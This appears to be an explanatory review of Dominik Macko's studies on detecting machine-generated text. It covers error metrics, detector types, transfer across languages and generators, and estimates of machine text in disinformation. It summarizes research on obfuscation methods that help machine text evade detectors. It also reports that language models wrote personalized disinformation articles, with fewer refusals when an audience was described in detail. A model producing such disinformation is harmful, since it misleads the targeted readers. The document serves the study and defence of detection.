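# Dominik Macko on the limits and reliability of machine-text detection

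## How machine-text detectors work and how their errors are counted

Machine-text detection means telling whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of writing to predict the next word, and it writes one predicted word at a time. A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-generated. It uses only the text itself, unlike a watermark test, which looks for a pattern that the model's operator deliberately added.

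Dominik Macko studies how well machine-text detectors work, mostly in languages other than English. He works at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava, whose staff page, *Dominik Macko*, lists him as a researcher; an older KInIT page listed him as a senior researcher. He previously worked on the security and energy use of networked devices. His regular co-authors include Robert Moro, Ivan Srba, Jakub Kopal and Maria Bielikova at KInIT, Adaku Uchendu at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Dongwon Lee at Pennsylvania State University. In *MULTITuDE*, a benchmark of news texts in 11 languages, Macko, Moro and colleagues (2023) warn of influence operations, disinformation, spam and unethical authorship. Macko and Kopal (2025) add fraud and plagiarism in *CEAID*, a benchmark for Central European languages. Readers cannot reliably detect machine text unaided; in earlier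 experiments they did only slightly better than guessing.

### From a text to a verdict

A detector computes a score for the text and calls the text machine-generated if the score reaches a threshold. *NormDetect* (2026) gives the example of a paraphrased machine-written abstract. A variant of Binoculars, a well-known detector, scored it 0.198 against a threshold of 0.200, so the abstract passed as human. Lowering that threshold by 0.002 would have reversed the verdict. The NormDetect system scored the same abstract 0.721 against a threshold of 0.508 and flagged it. The two detectors use different scales, so each score can be interpreted only against its own threshold.

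A **fine-tuned detector** gets its score from an existing language model that researchers have trained further on texts labelled "human" or "machine". For MULTITuDE, Macko and colleagues collected news articles by people and had eight language models write articles from the same headlines. They shortened texts where necessary so that the human and machine articles had similar lengths. Training adjusts the model so that its output, a value between 0 and 1, is high for machine texts and low for human ones. The detector reads up to 512 tokens of a new text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and returns a value, which the researchers compared with a default threshold of 0.5. They trained 315 detectors from seven base models, varying the training languages and the text generators.

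A fine-tuned detector learns whatever separates the human-written from the machine-written texts in its training data, which may include quirks of the particular generators, topics or languages represented there. This matters for detectors that someone else has already trained on other data. In *MultiSocial*, a benchmark of social-media texts, Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024) put these detectors in a separate category, "pre-trained".

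A **statistical detector** measures how predictable a text is. It runs the text through a language model, which need not be the one that wrote it, and records the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, which average −1.54. A more surprising sequence, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.002, averages −3.84. Machine text tends to have higher averages because a language model generates mostly tokens to which it assigns high probability.

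The detector known as Log-likelihood uses that average. Rank and Entropy use the same predictions. Rank averages the position of each actual word in the model's ranked list of candidates, and Entropy measures how uncertain the model was at each step. Perturbation methods such as DetectGPT use a second model to alter the text, then check whether the changes make it less probable. Changes to machine text tend to lower its probability, while changes to human text can raise or lower it. The extra runs take a lot of computation, so Macko's group left perturbation methods out of MultiSocial.

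Macko, Moro and colleagues (2024) explain in *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection* that researchers usually train a small separate classifier, such as a logistic regression, to turn a statistical detector's measurement into a decision about whether a machine wrote the text. The classifier learns the cutoff from labelled examples, so statistical detectors often need some training, though only a little.

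**Commercial services** give verdicts without revealing their methods. MULTITuDE tested two of them, GPTZero and ZeroGPT, through a paid interface. Neither company discloses its training data, training methods or model weights, so an outsider can count the service's errors but has little hope of tracing their cause.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector checks 100 human texts and 100 machine texts, and flags 80 of the machine texts and 10 of the human ones.

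- Its true positive rate, the share of machine texts that it catches, is 80%.
- Its false positive rate, the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, is 10%.
- Its precision, the share of flagged texts that really are machine-generated, is 80 out of 90, or 89%.

Lowering the threshold raises the two rates or leaves them unchanged, and raising it does the opposite. Precision also depends on how common machine texts are. If the two rates stay the same, precision falls as machine texts become rarer.

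Macko and colleagues warn in MULTITuDE that false positives, in which a detector labels human writing as machine-generated, are potentially worse than missed machine text. Other researchers have built their evaluation around that view. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) presents a method for keeping the false positive rate under a set limit and uses that rate as its primary measure.

Researchers also like to have one number for the whole performance. The F1 score of a class combines precision with recall, which is the share of the class that the detector recognises:

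F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the machine class in the example, precision is 0.89 and recall is 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.84. For the human class, the detector called 110 texts human and was right about 90 of them, so precision is 0.82. Recall is 0.90, which gives an F1 of 0.86. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, here 0.85, so both classes count equally even if one contains far fewer texts.

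### The detectors that flagged everything

The choice between these measures can make a useless detector look good. MULTITuDE pairs one set of human articles with texts from eight generators, so about 89% of its 29,295 test texts are machine-generated. Three of the statistical detectors, Rank, Entropy and DetectGPT, labelled every text machine-generated. Their accuracy, the share of all texts they classified correctly, was still 88.95%.

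Macro F1 exposes them:

- Machine class: every text is flagged and 88.95% of the flags are right, so precision is 0.8895 and recall is 1. F1 = 2 × 0.8895 × 1 / (0.8895 + 1) = 0.9415.
- Human class: the detector recognises no human text, so recall is 0 and F1 is 0.
- Macro F1 = (0.9415 + 0) / 2 = 0.47.

The false positive rate is 100%. A detector that labels every text as machine-written gets a macro F1 of 0.47 on this benchmark, so that score does not mean the detector is about halfway to perfect. Weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, would mostly hide the failure, because it would still be 0.8895 × 0.9415 ≈ 0.84.

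Word probabilities may still carry information, because the fault may lie in the last step, the logistic regression. It ran with default settings on mostly machine-generated training texts, where a classifier can do well by labelling every text machine-generated. When the researchers gave Entropy a tuned classifier of another type, it began to label some texts human, but it still flagged 98% of the human texts as machine-generated. MULTITuDE cannot show how well the underlying scores ranked the texts, because the researchers lacked the prediction probabilities needed to check.

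Macro F1 can also obscure how rarely a detector flags human texts. GPTZero wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the human texts in MULTITuDE, but it caught just 6% of the machine texts, and its macro F1 was 0.16, far below the scores of the three detectors that flagged every human text. A student or journalist under suspicion would rank GPTZero above those three.

A good macro F1 also does not guarantee an acceptable false positive rate. The best detector in MULTITuDE, a fine-tuned version of the multilingual model mDeBERTa, reached a macro F1 of 0.85 and a weighted F1 of 0.94, but it wrongly flagged 26% of the human texts. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) presents a tool that uses detectors from MULTITuDE. Its developers quote the two F1 figures as "high accuracy", and the tool shows users a gauge with four categories, from highly likely human to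 highly likely machine-generated. The 26% was measured at the default threshold, and the gauge may use different cut-offs. Users still need to know how often the gauge misclassifies human texts, which they cannot work out from either F1 figure.

### Why a high AUC does not make a detector usable

Unlike the measures so far, AUC does not depend on where the threshold is set. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

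Macko's later studies mostly use AUC as their main measure. This is sensible because AUC doesn't depend on where a detector's threshold is set, and badly placed thresholds may be why Rank and DetectGPT did poorly. But anyone who uses a detector has to pick one threshold. A detector can also raise its AUC by ranking texts well at thresholds nobody would choose, such as one where it flags half of all human authors.

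Detectors are therefore also measured by their true positive rate at 5% false positives, which is the share of machine texts they catch when the threshold is set so that they wrongly flag 5% of human texts. Macko and Kopal report this figure alongside AUC as an indication of performance "in the wild". *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Macko, Moro and Srba, 2025) also reports both figures, for fine-tuned detectors tested on texts unlike most of their training data. One of its test sets comes from SemEval-2024, a research competition, and the other, MIX, combines existing collections with texts from 75 generators.

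| Detector | Test texts | AUC | Machine texts caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (statistical) | Central European news and social media | 0.79 | 41% |
| Binoculars (statistical) | Central European news and social media | 0.77 | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it (fine-tuned) | SemEval | 0.94 | 83% |
| Yi-1.5-6B (fine-tuned) | SemEval | 0.89 | 0% |
| mDeBERTa-v3-base (fine-tuned) | SemEval | 0.87 | 68% |
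| Gemma-2-9b-it (fine-tuned) | MIX | 0.89 | 52% |

On the SemEval texts, Yi-1.5-6B has a higher AUC than mDeBERTa, but it catches no machine texts when its false positive rate is limited to 5%, while mDeBERTa catches two thirds of them. This is probably because human and machine texts tie for Yi-1.5-6B's highest score. Suppose that the detector in the example with 100 human and 100 machine texts gives a score of 1 to the texts it flags and 0 to the rest. Its AUC is 0.85, but 10 human texts share the top score with 80 machine texts, so any threshold that catches a machine text also flags at least 10% of the human ones. Its true positive rate under the 5% limit is therefore zero. Macko, Moro and Srba describe this problem in another detector, the study's baseline, which had an AUC of 0.83 on the SemEval texts but could only meet the 5% limit by flagging nothing.

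Even the figures at 5% somewhat overstate performance. The thresholds behind the table come from the ROC curve, which an operator facing unlabelled posts cannot draw because it requires knowing which texts are human. In their 2024 study, Macko and colleagues call performance at thresholds chosen this way "not actually achievable". MultiSocial used a stricter method, setting each threshold at 5% false positives on the training texts and then applying it to the test texts. Two statistical detectors with nearly the same AUC got different macro F1 scores under this method. DetectLLM-LRR, with an AUC of 0.75, scored 0.25, while Fast-DetectGPT, with an AUC of 0.74, scored 0.36.

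A threshold that works on one collection can fail badly on another. In the robustness study, Macko and colleagues chose a single threshold for each detector to maximize average macro F1 across four test sets. At its threshold of 0.999, the baseline detector wrongly flagged 1.8% of human texts in a news collection of the kind it had trained on, but 37.5% in SemEval and 40.2% in MIX. The researchers used all four test sets to choose the threshold, which is more information than an operator would have.

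## Detection in other languages, on new text generators and after disguise

Thresholds fail on new collections because the texts differ from those the detector was trained on, whether in language, topic, style or generator. Researchers call such texts out-of-distribution. Most text a detector is used on is out-of-distribution to some degree, so its scores on familiar text are a poor guide to how well it will work in practice.

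### Languages the detector has not seen

When Macko and colleagues built MULTITuDE in 2023, most collections of machine text were in English. MULTITuDE contains 74,081 news texts in 11 languages. People wrote 7,992 of them, and eight generators, including GPT-4 and the first LLaMA, wrote the rest. The training texts are only in English, Spanish and Russian. The test texts cover those three languages, two languages related to each, such as German and Dutch for English, and Arabic and Chinese, which are unrelated to the three.

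Detectors trained on English averaged a macro F1 of 0.93 on English and 0.69 on the other ten languages. The table shows averages for seven of the test languages.

| Training texts | English | German | Spanish | Czech | Ukrainian | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| English, three times as many | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
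| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Russian | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| All three languages | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

These tests used about as many human texts as machine texts, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The English-trained detectors scored barely higher than that on Arabic. Tripling the number of English training texts hardly helped, but a training set of the same size split among three languages raised the Arabic score to 0.85.

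Training a detector on one language helps it detect machine text in related languages, as Russian and Ukrainian show. Script also matters, as detectors trained on Russian did worse on Czech, a Slavic language written in Latin letters, than on Arabic, which is unrelated to Russian. English is an exception, since Spanish was a better training language even for German and Dutch, which are closer to English. Macko and colleagues suspect that this is because English dominates the data on which both generators and detectors were first trained, and they call English an "inappropriate default".

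The best single detector in MULTITuDE, which had a macro F1 of 0.85 and wrongly flagged 26% of human texts, was trained on all three languages and all eight generators. Macko and colleagues concluded that even the best detectors could not reliably detect machine text, and wrote that they did not intend the detectors, in their current form, to classify texts automatically in practice. The tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* still runs a set of these detectors. It classifies a text sentence by sentence, although the detectors were trained on news articles.

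The group has since collected training texts in many more languages for MultiSocial, which has 472,097 social-media texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. Macko and colleagues made the machine texts by having seven generators paraphrase people's posts three times over. The seven detectors they fine-tuned on this collection had AUCs between 0.95 and 0.98. Detectors others had trained on different data reached at most 0.76, and statistical detectors at most 0.75. The comparison favours the fine-tuned detectors because they had trained on the same kind of posts, from the same generators.

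CEAID covers Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. Macko and Kopal trained detectors on every combination of the first five languages, using the same number of training texts each time. Training on all five gave an average AUC of 0.967, training on German and Polish gave 0.966, and training on a single language gave between 0.933 and 0.954. The detectors trained on all five languages scored 0.969 on Slovak and 0.941 on Slovenian, neither of which was in the training data. Detectors trained only on Croatian scored 0.859 on Slovenian, even though the two languages are closely related and spoken in neighbouring countries.

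These results are much better than MULTITuDE's, though AUC and macro F1 are different measures. But CEAID's eight generators all date from about mid-2024 or before, and include GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Vicuna, an early Mistral model and an unspecified version of Gemini. By the time Macko and Kopal published the benchmark in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, few people were still writing with such models. CEAID therefore shows that detection can carry over between neighbouring languages, but not how well it works there on current machine text.

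*DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark with somewhat newer generators, supports the first point. It uses texts in eight major languages from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. A fine-tuned mDeBERTa detector had a macro F1 of almost 1.00 on familiar text and 0.98 on languages missing from its training data. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it still scored 0.96 on those languages.

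For smaller languages, the only detectors available to download may be ones trained on English. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested five of these on Kazakh passages that provably existed before ChatGPT. One flagged 81% of the human passages, another flagged 80% of the student reports and essays, and a third flagged almost nothing, human or machine. If 5% of submitted texts were machine-written, 97% of the first detector's flags would be on human-written texts. When thresholds were reset to give 1% false positives on other Kazakh texts, none of the detectors caught more than 1.3% of the machine passages.

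Ozaman, a native speaker, rechecked 52 of the Kazakh human-written passages and found 19 defective, mostly broken or cut short. But the detector with the 81% rate also flagged 28 of the 33 sound ones. Script was again a problem. Kazakhstan is moving from Cyrillic to a Latin-based alphabet, and no detector with a calibrated threshold could handle machine text in the new letters unless the system first standardised the script.

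### New generators and unfamiliar topics

Detectors transfer best between generators that produce similar text. In MULTITuDE, Macko and colleagues trained detectors on the output of one generator and tested them on the others. The generators fell into two groups, one with three OpenAI models, Alpaca and Vicuna, and the other with LLaMA and two other Meta models. Detectors that did well on GPT-4 tended to do well on GPT-3.5 (a correlation of 0.97) and badly on LLaMA (−0.49). The researchers suggest that generators within a group have similar architectures. But Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA further trained on OpenAI models' output, so the text a generator is trained on probably matters more than its architecture.

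In the 2025 robustness study, the baseline was an mDeBERTa detector trained on MultiSocial and an enlarged MULTITuDE. It had an AUC of 0.97 on familiar kinds of posts and 0.99 on familiar kinds of news articles. On MIX, the collection with texts from 75 generators, its AUC fell to 0.55, which is close to chance.

Macko and colleagues then trained five models on a broader mixture with more human texts, more languages and some disguised machine texts. For each model, they kept the version saved during training that did best on a 2,000-text sample of MIX. The new mDeBERTa detector scored 0.67 on MIX, and Gemma-2-9b-it, a far larger model, scored 0.89. Much of the gain over the baseline therefore probably comes from the larger model rather than the new training mixture. Gemma detected only 52% of the machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate. At its default threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged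 22% of the human texts in MIX, compared with 4% of the human news articles. The MIX results may slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers used texts from MIX to choose which version to test.

MIX changes generators, topics and kinds of writing together, so the study cannot show which change made detection worse. Wu and colleagues tested them separately and found that topic and genre mattered more than the generator. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, their mDeBERTa detector had a macro F1 of 0.99 on unseen generators but 0.91 on unseen kinds of writing, such as novels or academic papers. However, all four of their generators are mainstream commercial models and may resemble one another. Unusual generators can be much harder to detect. Ozaman trained an mDeBERTa detector on Kazakh text from four widely used models, and it ranked texts from unseen generators well,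 with an AUC of 0.98. But at a threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught only 47% of passages from KazLLM and 63% from Sherkala, two models built for Kazakh.

Competitions test detectors on texts that the entrants have not seen. *mdok of KInIT* (Macko, 2025) describes mdok, a system built on fine-tuned Qwen3 models that won both parts of the 2025 detection task at PAN, an annual series of text-analysis competitions. In the first part, entrants had to determine whether a person or a machine had written each text. According to PAN's final results table in *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025), mdok wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts and missed 1.8% of machine texts. Its average over five measures is 0.989 in that table and 0.899 in Macko's paper, which predates the release of the test labels. It ranks first in both.

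Those error rates apply to PAN's texts. Before the competition, Macko trained the same base model on PAN's training texts alone. It had an AUC of 0.999 on PAN's validation texts but 0.65 on the MIX sample, which is a broader mixture. The finished mdok detector won the competition but reached only 0.70 on the MIX sample, even though Macko had used that sample to choose which version to submit.

In the second part of the task, entrants had to sort texts into six classes, including human writing that a machine had polished, machine writing that a person had edited, and texts that a person began and a machine continued. Bevendorff (2025), in *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN*, counts 21 entries. mdok won, correctly classifying an average of 64% of the texts in each class, compared with 48% for the organisers' baseline. Wu and colleagues found a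 similar difficulty when they added human text revised by a language model as a third class. Their mDeBERTa detector still scored 0.97 on familiar text, but only 0.76 on unseen languages and 0.79 on unseen kinds of writing.

*Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) still describes detection as a challenge, especially across different kinds of text and when a generator's style has been disguised. In *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, Thorat (2026) reports placing second with an average score of 0.974 and attributes the result to carefully chosen training data.

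A newer approach is to ask a general-purpose model, rather than a specialised detector, whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 models released between 2023 and 2026 write 1,000 texts each. Every model then judged all of these texts and 1,000 human ones. The two oldest models averaged an F1 of 0.23 for the machine class, while the eight newest, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.93. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 0.99.

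The newest models' better writing also made their texts harder to detect. As judges, these models missed 13% of one another's texts but only 6–7% of texts by older models, and they wrongly flagged 3.6% of the human texts. The judges' improvement still far outweighed the added difficulty. But the test was fairly easy, because the generators followed a single instruction to write plain prose and nobody disguised the results. The newer models may also have been trained on the human texts, which came from a public dataset.

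### Machine text in disguise

Machine text can be altered to pass as human. For their 2024 benchmark, Macko and colleagues applied 10 automatic obfuscation methods to the MULTITuDE texts in all 11 languages and ran 37 detectors on the results. They measured each method's success as the share of machine texts that a detector caught before the alteration but missed afterwards. To keep weak detectors from distorting the averages, they counted only those with an AUC above 0.8 on the unaltered texts in that language.

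The methods' average success rates ranged from 3% to 57%. Only 13 of the 110 combinations of method and language reached 50%. Two of the 13 involved a method that often ruined the text. After three people checked samples for readability, the researchers rejected that method and one other as unusable across languages, partly because the output was sometimes in the wrong language.

The remaining 11 combinations all involved the same kind of disguise. The researchers expect that cleaning a text before running the detector would counter this kind, but they did not test that. They ran each method only once and without adapting it, so a determined opponent might do better than these averages.

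They tested a different remedy, adding altered machine texts to the training data. This raised the average AUC against the most effective disguise from 0.86 to 0.98, but made little difference against most others and lowered the AUC on unaltered text from 0.94 to 0.91. An operator who expects little disguise might reasonably choose not to train on altered texts.

Disguising the text hurt detectors trained only on English the most. Their AUC fell by 15% on average, compared with 6% for detectors trained on three languages. The drop was only 4% on English text but 24% on Dutch, so disguise affects these detectors much more when the language is also unfamiliar.

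How well a detector handles disguised text also depends on the model behind it. In CEAID, Macko and Kopal tested the most effective disguise from the 2024 benchmark on detectors that had not been trained on it. The AUC of a Llama-3.2-3B detector fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, while that of an XLM-RoBERTa detector fell from 0.95 to 0.52. The AUC of Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector, fell from 0.80 to 0.08, so it nearly always rated the disguised machine texts as more human than the human ones.

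The evidence on paraphrasing conflicts. In CEAID, paraphrasing made machine texts slightly easier for the fine-tuned detectors to catch, raising the Llama detector's AUC from 0.97 to 0.99. But when Wu and colleagues tested paraphrased texts, the macro F1 of their mDeBERTa detector fell from almost 1.00 to 0.73. A likely reason for the difference is that CEAID's detectors had already been trained on paraphrases, since half of their training texts came from MultiSocial, where all the machine texts are paraphrases of human posts.

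### What a detector learns from its training data

Some of the differences that a fine-tuned detector learns come from the way generators write. Others come from the way researchers collected the texts.

Ozaman shows how the second sort can lead to false accusations. In the Kazakh training data, 18.5% of machine texts had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of human passages, so shortness became a sign of machine authorship. At its default threshold, the mDeBERTa detector flagged 8% of human passages at full length, but 24% of the same passages when given only their first 50 words.

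Ozaman also trained a simple classifier on 23 surface measurements, including variation in sentence length and the frequency of punctuation marks and digits. It had no access to the texts' content, but its AUC was 0.979, close to the fine-tuned detector's 0.998. The human passages were extracts from published pages and the machine texts were complete compositions, so both detectors partly distinguished the texts by form rather than authorship. Ozaman therefore treats these AUCs as an upper limit on what to expect with real submissions.

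*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports the same problem with hand-picked clues in a related PAN competition task. The team's clues to particular generators separated the classes strongly in training but never appeared in texts from another domain. Broader measures, such as vocabulary richness, could still be calculated for every text, but this does not guarantee a correct classification.

Detectors fail in similar ways on other languages, new generators and disguised text because the clues they rely on can be lost. A clue learned from English wording may have no counterpart in Arabic, text from a new generator may lack the patterns of older ones, and people who disguise text remove or hide the clues on purpose. In each case the detector still returns a score, but the score doesn't show that the clues are missing.

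More varied training data helps because a clue that holds across many languages and generators is less likely to be a quirk of one dataset, but it does not guarantee success on a new generator. Ozaman's final system combined a fine-tuned and a statistical detector, matched the lengths of human and machine training texts, and set separate thresholds for short passages. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85% of machine texts from familiar generators, but only 61% from the two Kazakh-built models. Ozaman had chosen the system's settings while looking at the test results. Adding text from the Kazakh-built models to the training data did not reliably close the gap.

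## What detectors can and cannot show about disinformation

Outside a benchmark, researchers can't check most of a detector's results, because they rarely know whether a person or a language model wrote a given social-media post. They have to estimate the detector's errors from labelled texts and assume that real posts are similar. Macko's group relied on that assumption when it set out to measure how much disinformation (false content spread deliberately) comes from language models.

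### Machine text in fact-checked posts

In *Beyond Speculation* (2025), Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and five co-authors looked for machine text in existing collections of real posts and news articles. The IEEE Computer Society's magazine *Computer* published the study in 2026. One collection, MultiClaim, matches social-media posts with professional fact-checkers' reports on the posts' claims. The vast majority of these posts are disinformation, according to KInIT's *V3.1 Výskumná správa o modeloch a metódach robustnej detekcie strojovo-generovaného textu* (2026), a Slovak-language project report that describes the method.

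The researchers had no labels to check their results against, so they tried to minimize false positives. They combined two detectors built on Gemma-2-9b-it. One came from their robustness study, and they trained the other on data from a recent multilingual detection competition. They counted a post as machine-generated only if one detector gave it a probability of exactly 1.0 and the other did not give it exactly 0.0. In Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, they ignored the competition-trained detector because it wrongly flagged too many human texts in those languages.

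| Texts | Share flagged as machine-generated |
|---|---|
| MultiClaim posts, 2019 and earlier | about 0.9% |
| MultiClaim posts, 2021 | 0.93% |
| MultiClaim posts, 2023 | 1.85% |
| US election tweets, start of the 2024 data | 0.44% |
| US election tweets, end of the 2024 data | 2.39% |
| Real news | 2.61% |
| Fake news | 3.27% |

In MultiClaim, the flagged share rose most between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It also varied by language, reaching 4.7% in Polish and 4.2% in French. For the election tweets, the study's text puts the start of the rise in January 2024, but the data it describes begin in May.

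### How many of the flags are right

Macko and his co-authors put the combined detector's precision at 93% or more. KInIT similarly argues that the flagged MultiClaim posts are very probably machine-generated, because the detector wrongly flagged at most 5.7% of human texts in five labelled collections. But the 93% figure applies only where machine text is about as common as in the test collections, which were about half machine text or more. Machine text is probably far less common among fact-checked posts.

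The size of the problem can be worked out from the study's own error rates, although the study does not make this calculation. On labelled social-media texts, the combined detector caught 49.9% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 1.08% of human ones. Suppose that it has the same error rates on 10,000 fact-checked posts, of which 200 are machine-written:

- It correctly flags 200 × 0.499 ≈ 100 machine-written posts.
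- It wrongly flags 9,800 × 0.0108 ≈ 106 human-written posts.
- Its precision is 100 / (100 + 106) ≈ 49%.

The detector is the same in every row of the next table, and only the number of machine-written posts changes.

| Machine-written posts out of 10,000 | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,495 | 54 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 499 | 97 | 84% |
| 200 | 100 | 106 | 49% |
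| 100 | 50 | 107 | 32% |

With these error rates, precision reaches 93% only if at least 22% of the posts are machine-written. The MultiClaim results give no evidence of a share close to that.

### What the rise still shows

The older posts give a rough check on the false positive rate. Language models could not write well in many languages before 2020, so KInIT attributes the 0.9% of posts flagged from that period to false positives or older tools, such as translation programs and automatic proofreaders. The 2021 share is almost the same and slightly below the 1.08% that the detector wrongly flagged in the labelled texts, so false positives alone could account for it.

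They cannot account for the 2023 share unless the false positive rate rose. Suppose that it stayed at 0.93% and that the detector still caught 49.9% of machine texts. If p is the share of 2023 posts that were machine-written, then:

0.499p + 0.0093(1 − p) = 0.0185

p = (0.0185 − 0.0093) / (0.499 − 0.0093) ≈ 0.019

About 1.9% of the posts were therefore machine-written. The detector flagged 185 of every 10,000 posts, of which about 94 were machine-written and 91 were not. On these assumptions the rise is real, but a flagged post is about as likely to have been written by a person as by a machine.

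Both assumptions could be wrong. The false positive rate would have to double to explain the whole rise. That is possible, because the rate differed a good deal between the labelled collections, and fact-checkers may have covered a different mix of languages, platforms or topics in 2023. But the increase came right after ChatGPT's release, which makes a real change more likely. The detector may also have caught a smaller share of machine texts than it did in the tests. If it caught only 25%, the estimate for 2023 would double to 3.8%.

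The election tweets provide stronger evidence. At the start, the detector flagged only 0.44% of them, so its false positive rate on those tweets was at most about 0.44%. If the rate was still 0.44% at the end, about 3.9% of the tweets at that point were machine-written, and about 82% of the flags were correct. So the same rule can be fairly precise on one collection, while only slightly more than half of its flags are correct on another.

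The differences between languages are the weakest of the results. If the false positive rate in Polish were 0.93%, a flagged share of 4.7% would mean that nearly 8% of Polish posts were machine-written. If that rate were 4.7%, there might be no machine-written Polish posts. The researchers had already found high false positive rates in four other languages, and KInIT reports that Polish was one of the two hardest languages for detectors in CEAID.

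### Disinformation tailored to an audience

Someone spreading disinformation can ask a language model to adapt it to a particular group of readers. In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024), Zugecova, Macko and colleagues tested whether models would do this and whether detectors would still recognise the results. They chose six false narratives about health and politics and seven broad audiences, such as students, parents and European conservatives. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, wrote 2,268 news articles in English. Some requests named no audience, some only named one, and others also described it in detail.

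Most of the models wrote articles well suited to their audience. Three language models rated the articles, and their average ratings on a sample of 109 correlated at 0.76 with those of five people. Describing the audience in detail cut the number of refusals by about a third. Most refusals came from Gemma 2, which refused roughly two thirds of its requests.

Personalised articles were slightly harder to detect. The table shows the share of machine texts that each of three detectors caught.

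| Audience in the request | Gemma-2-9b-it (fine-tuned) | Detection-Longformer (pre-trained) | Binoculars (statistical) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| Name only | 99.6% | 85.2% | 82.9% | 89.2% |
| Detailed description | 99.6% | 83.3% | 80.3% | 87.7% |

Zugecova and colleagues do not know why detection got worse. They speculate that this is because detectors are trained on little personalised text, but note that something else, such as the length of the request, might be responsible.

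The lack of false positive rates matters more than a drop of three percentage points. The test had no human-written articles, so it could not measure false positives, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The researchers set the thresholds on an earlier collection with 1,200 machine-written articles and only 73 human-written ones. On that collection, the Gemma detector had a macro F1 of 0.83 and Binoculars had 0.46. Flagging every article would have given 0.49.

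KInIT's *V3.3 Výskumná správa o obohatených datasetoch pre trénovanie modelov* (2026) describes how the group later added personalised texts to a detector's training data. An mDeBERTa detector trained on news caught 97.0% of the articles with a detailed audience description. After the researchers added 4,196 personalised texts from a single model, it caught 99.7%.

The improvement on social-media texts is harder to interpret. The original detector caught 92–94% of machine-written posts in ten languages, and adding 25,181 personalised texts to its training data raised this to 99.9%. The added texts were all machine-generated in the style of social media, while the rest of the training data was news articles. The detector might therefore have learned to flag anything that looks like a social-media post.

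KInIT rules out this possibility because the detector's AUC on MultiSocial was well above 0.5, but a detector with an AUC of 0.78 can still flag every human post if its threshold is too low. The added texts also barely changed the AUC, which went from 0.780 to 0.775. A different addition, which included 41,637 human texts, raised the AUC to 0.815 and the share of machine-written posts caught to 98%. That is better evidence of an improvement, though KInIT gives no false positive rate for either version.

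### Machine origin as a warning sign

Correctly identifying a post as machine-written does not show that the post is false. RobIndAI, a 20-month KInIT project that began in November 2024, is based on the assumption that machine-generated text and disinformation are connected. Its web page, KInIT's *RobIndAI*, calls machine-generated text a "positive indicator of mass-spread disinformation". This is somewhat reasonable, since language models make it easy to write many versions of the same false story. But machine origin is a useful indicator only if machine text is more common in disinformation than in other writing.

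MultiClaim contains little besides disinformation, so it cannot show whether machine-generated text is more common in disinformation than in other text. The news articles in *Beyond Speculation* allow that comparison, and the difference is small. The detector flagged 3.27% of fake news and 2.61% of real news. In a collection with equal numbers of both, a flagged article would have a 56% chance of being fake, compared with 50% for an article picked at random.

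False positives hide part of the difference between fake and real articles. If the detector's error rates on social-media texts also applied to these articles, about 4.5% of the fake articles and 3.1% of the real ones would be machine-written. A perfect detector would then raise the chance that a flagged article was fake to 59%, but it would still miss more than 95% of the fake articles, because people wrote them.

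*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* tries to get around this problem by separating harmful machine text from legitimate uses, such as translation and grammar correction. It states that its detector, which comes from MULTITuDE, focuses only on machine text intended for malicious purposes. But the detector's training doesn't enable it to do this, because the labels in MULTITuDE don't record an article's purpose, so it cannot distinguish propaganda from a charity's appeal translated with a language model.

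KInIT also presents detection as an indicator of a text's credibility, which implies that readers should trust machine-written text less. That may be reasonable for an anonymous post full of unsupported claims, since a model can produce fluent text without checking any of it. It is much less reasonable for a post by someone who writes in a second language and uses a model to correct the grammar. As more people use models this way, a flagged post becomes more likely to be machine-written, but the fact that a model wrote it becomes weaker evidence of disinformation.

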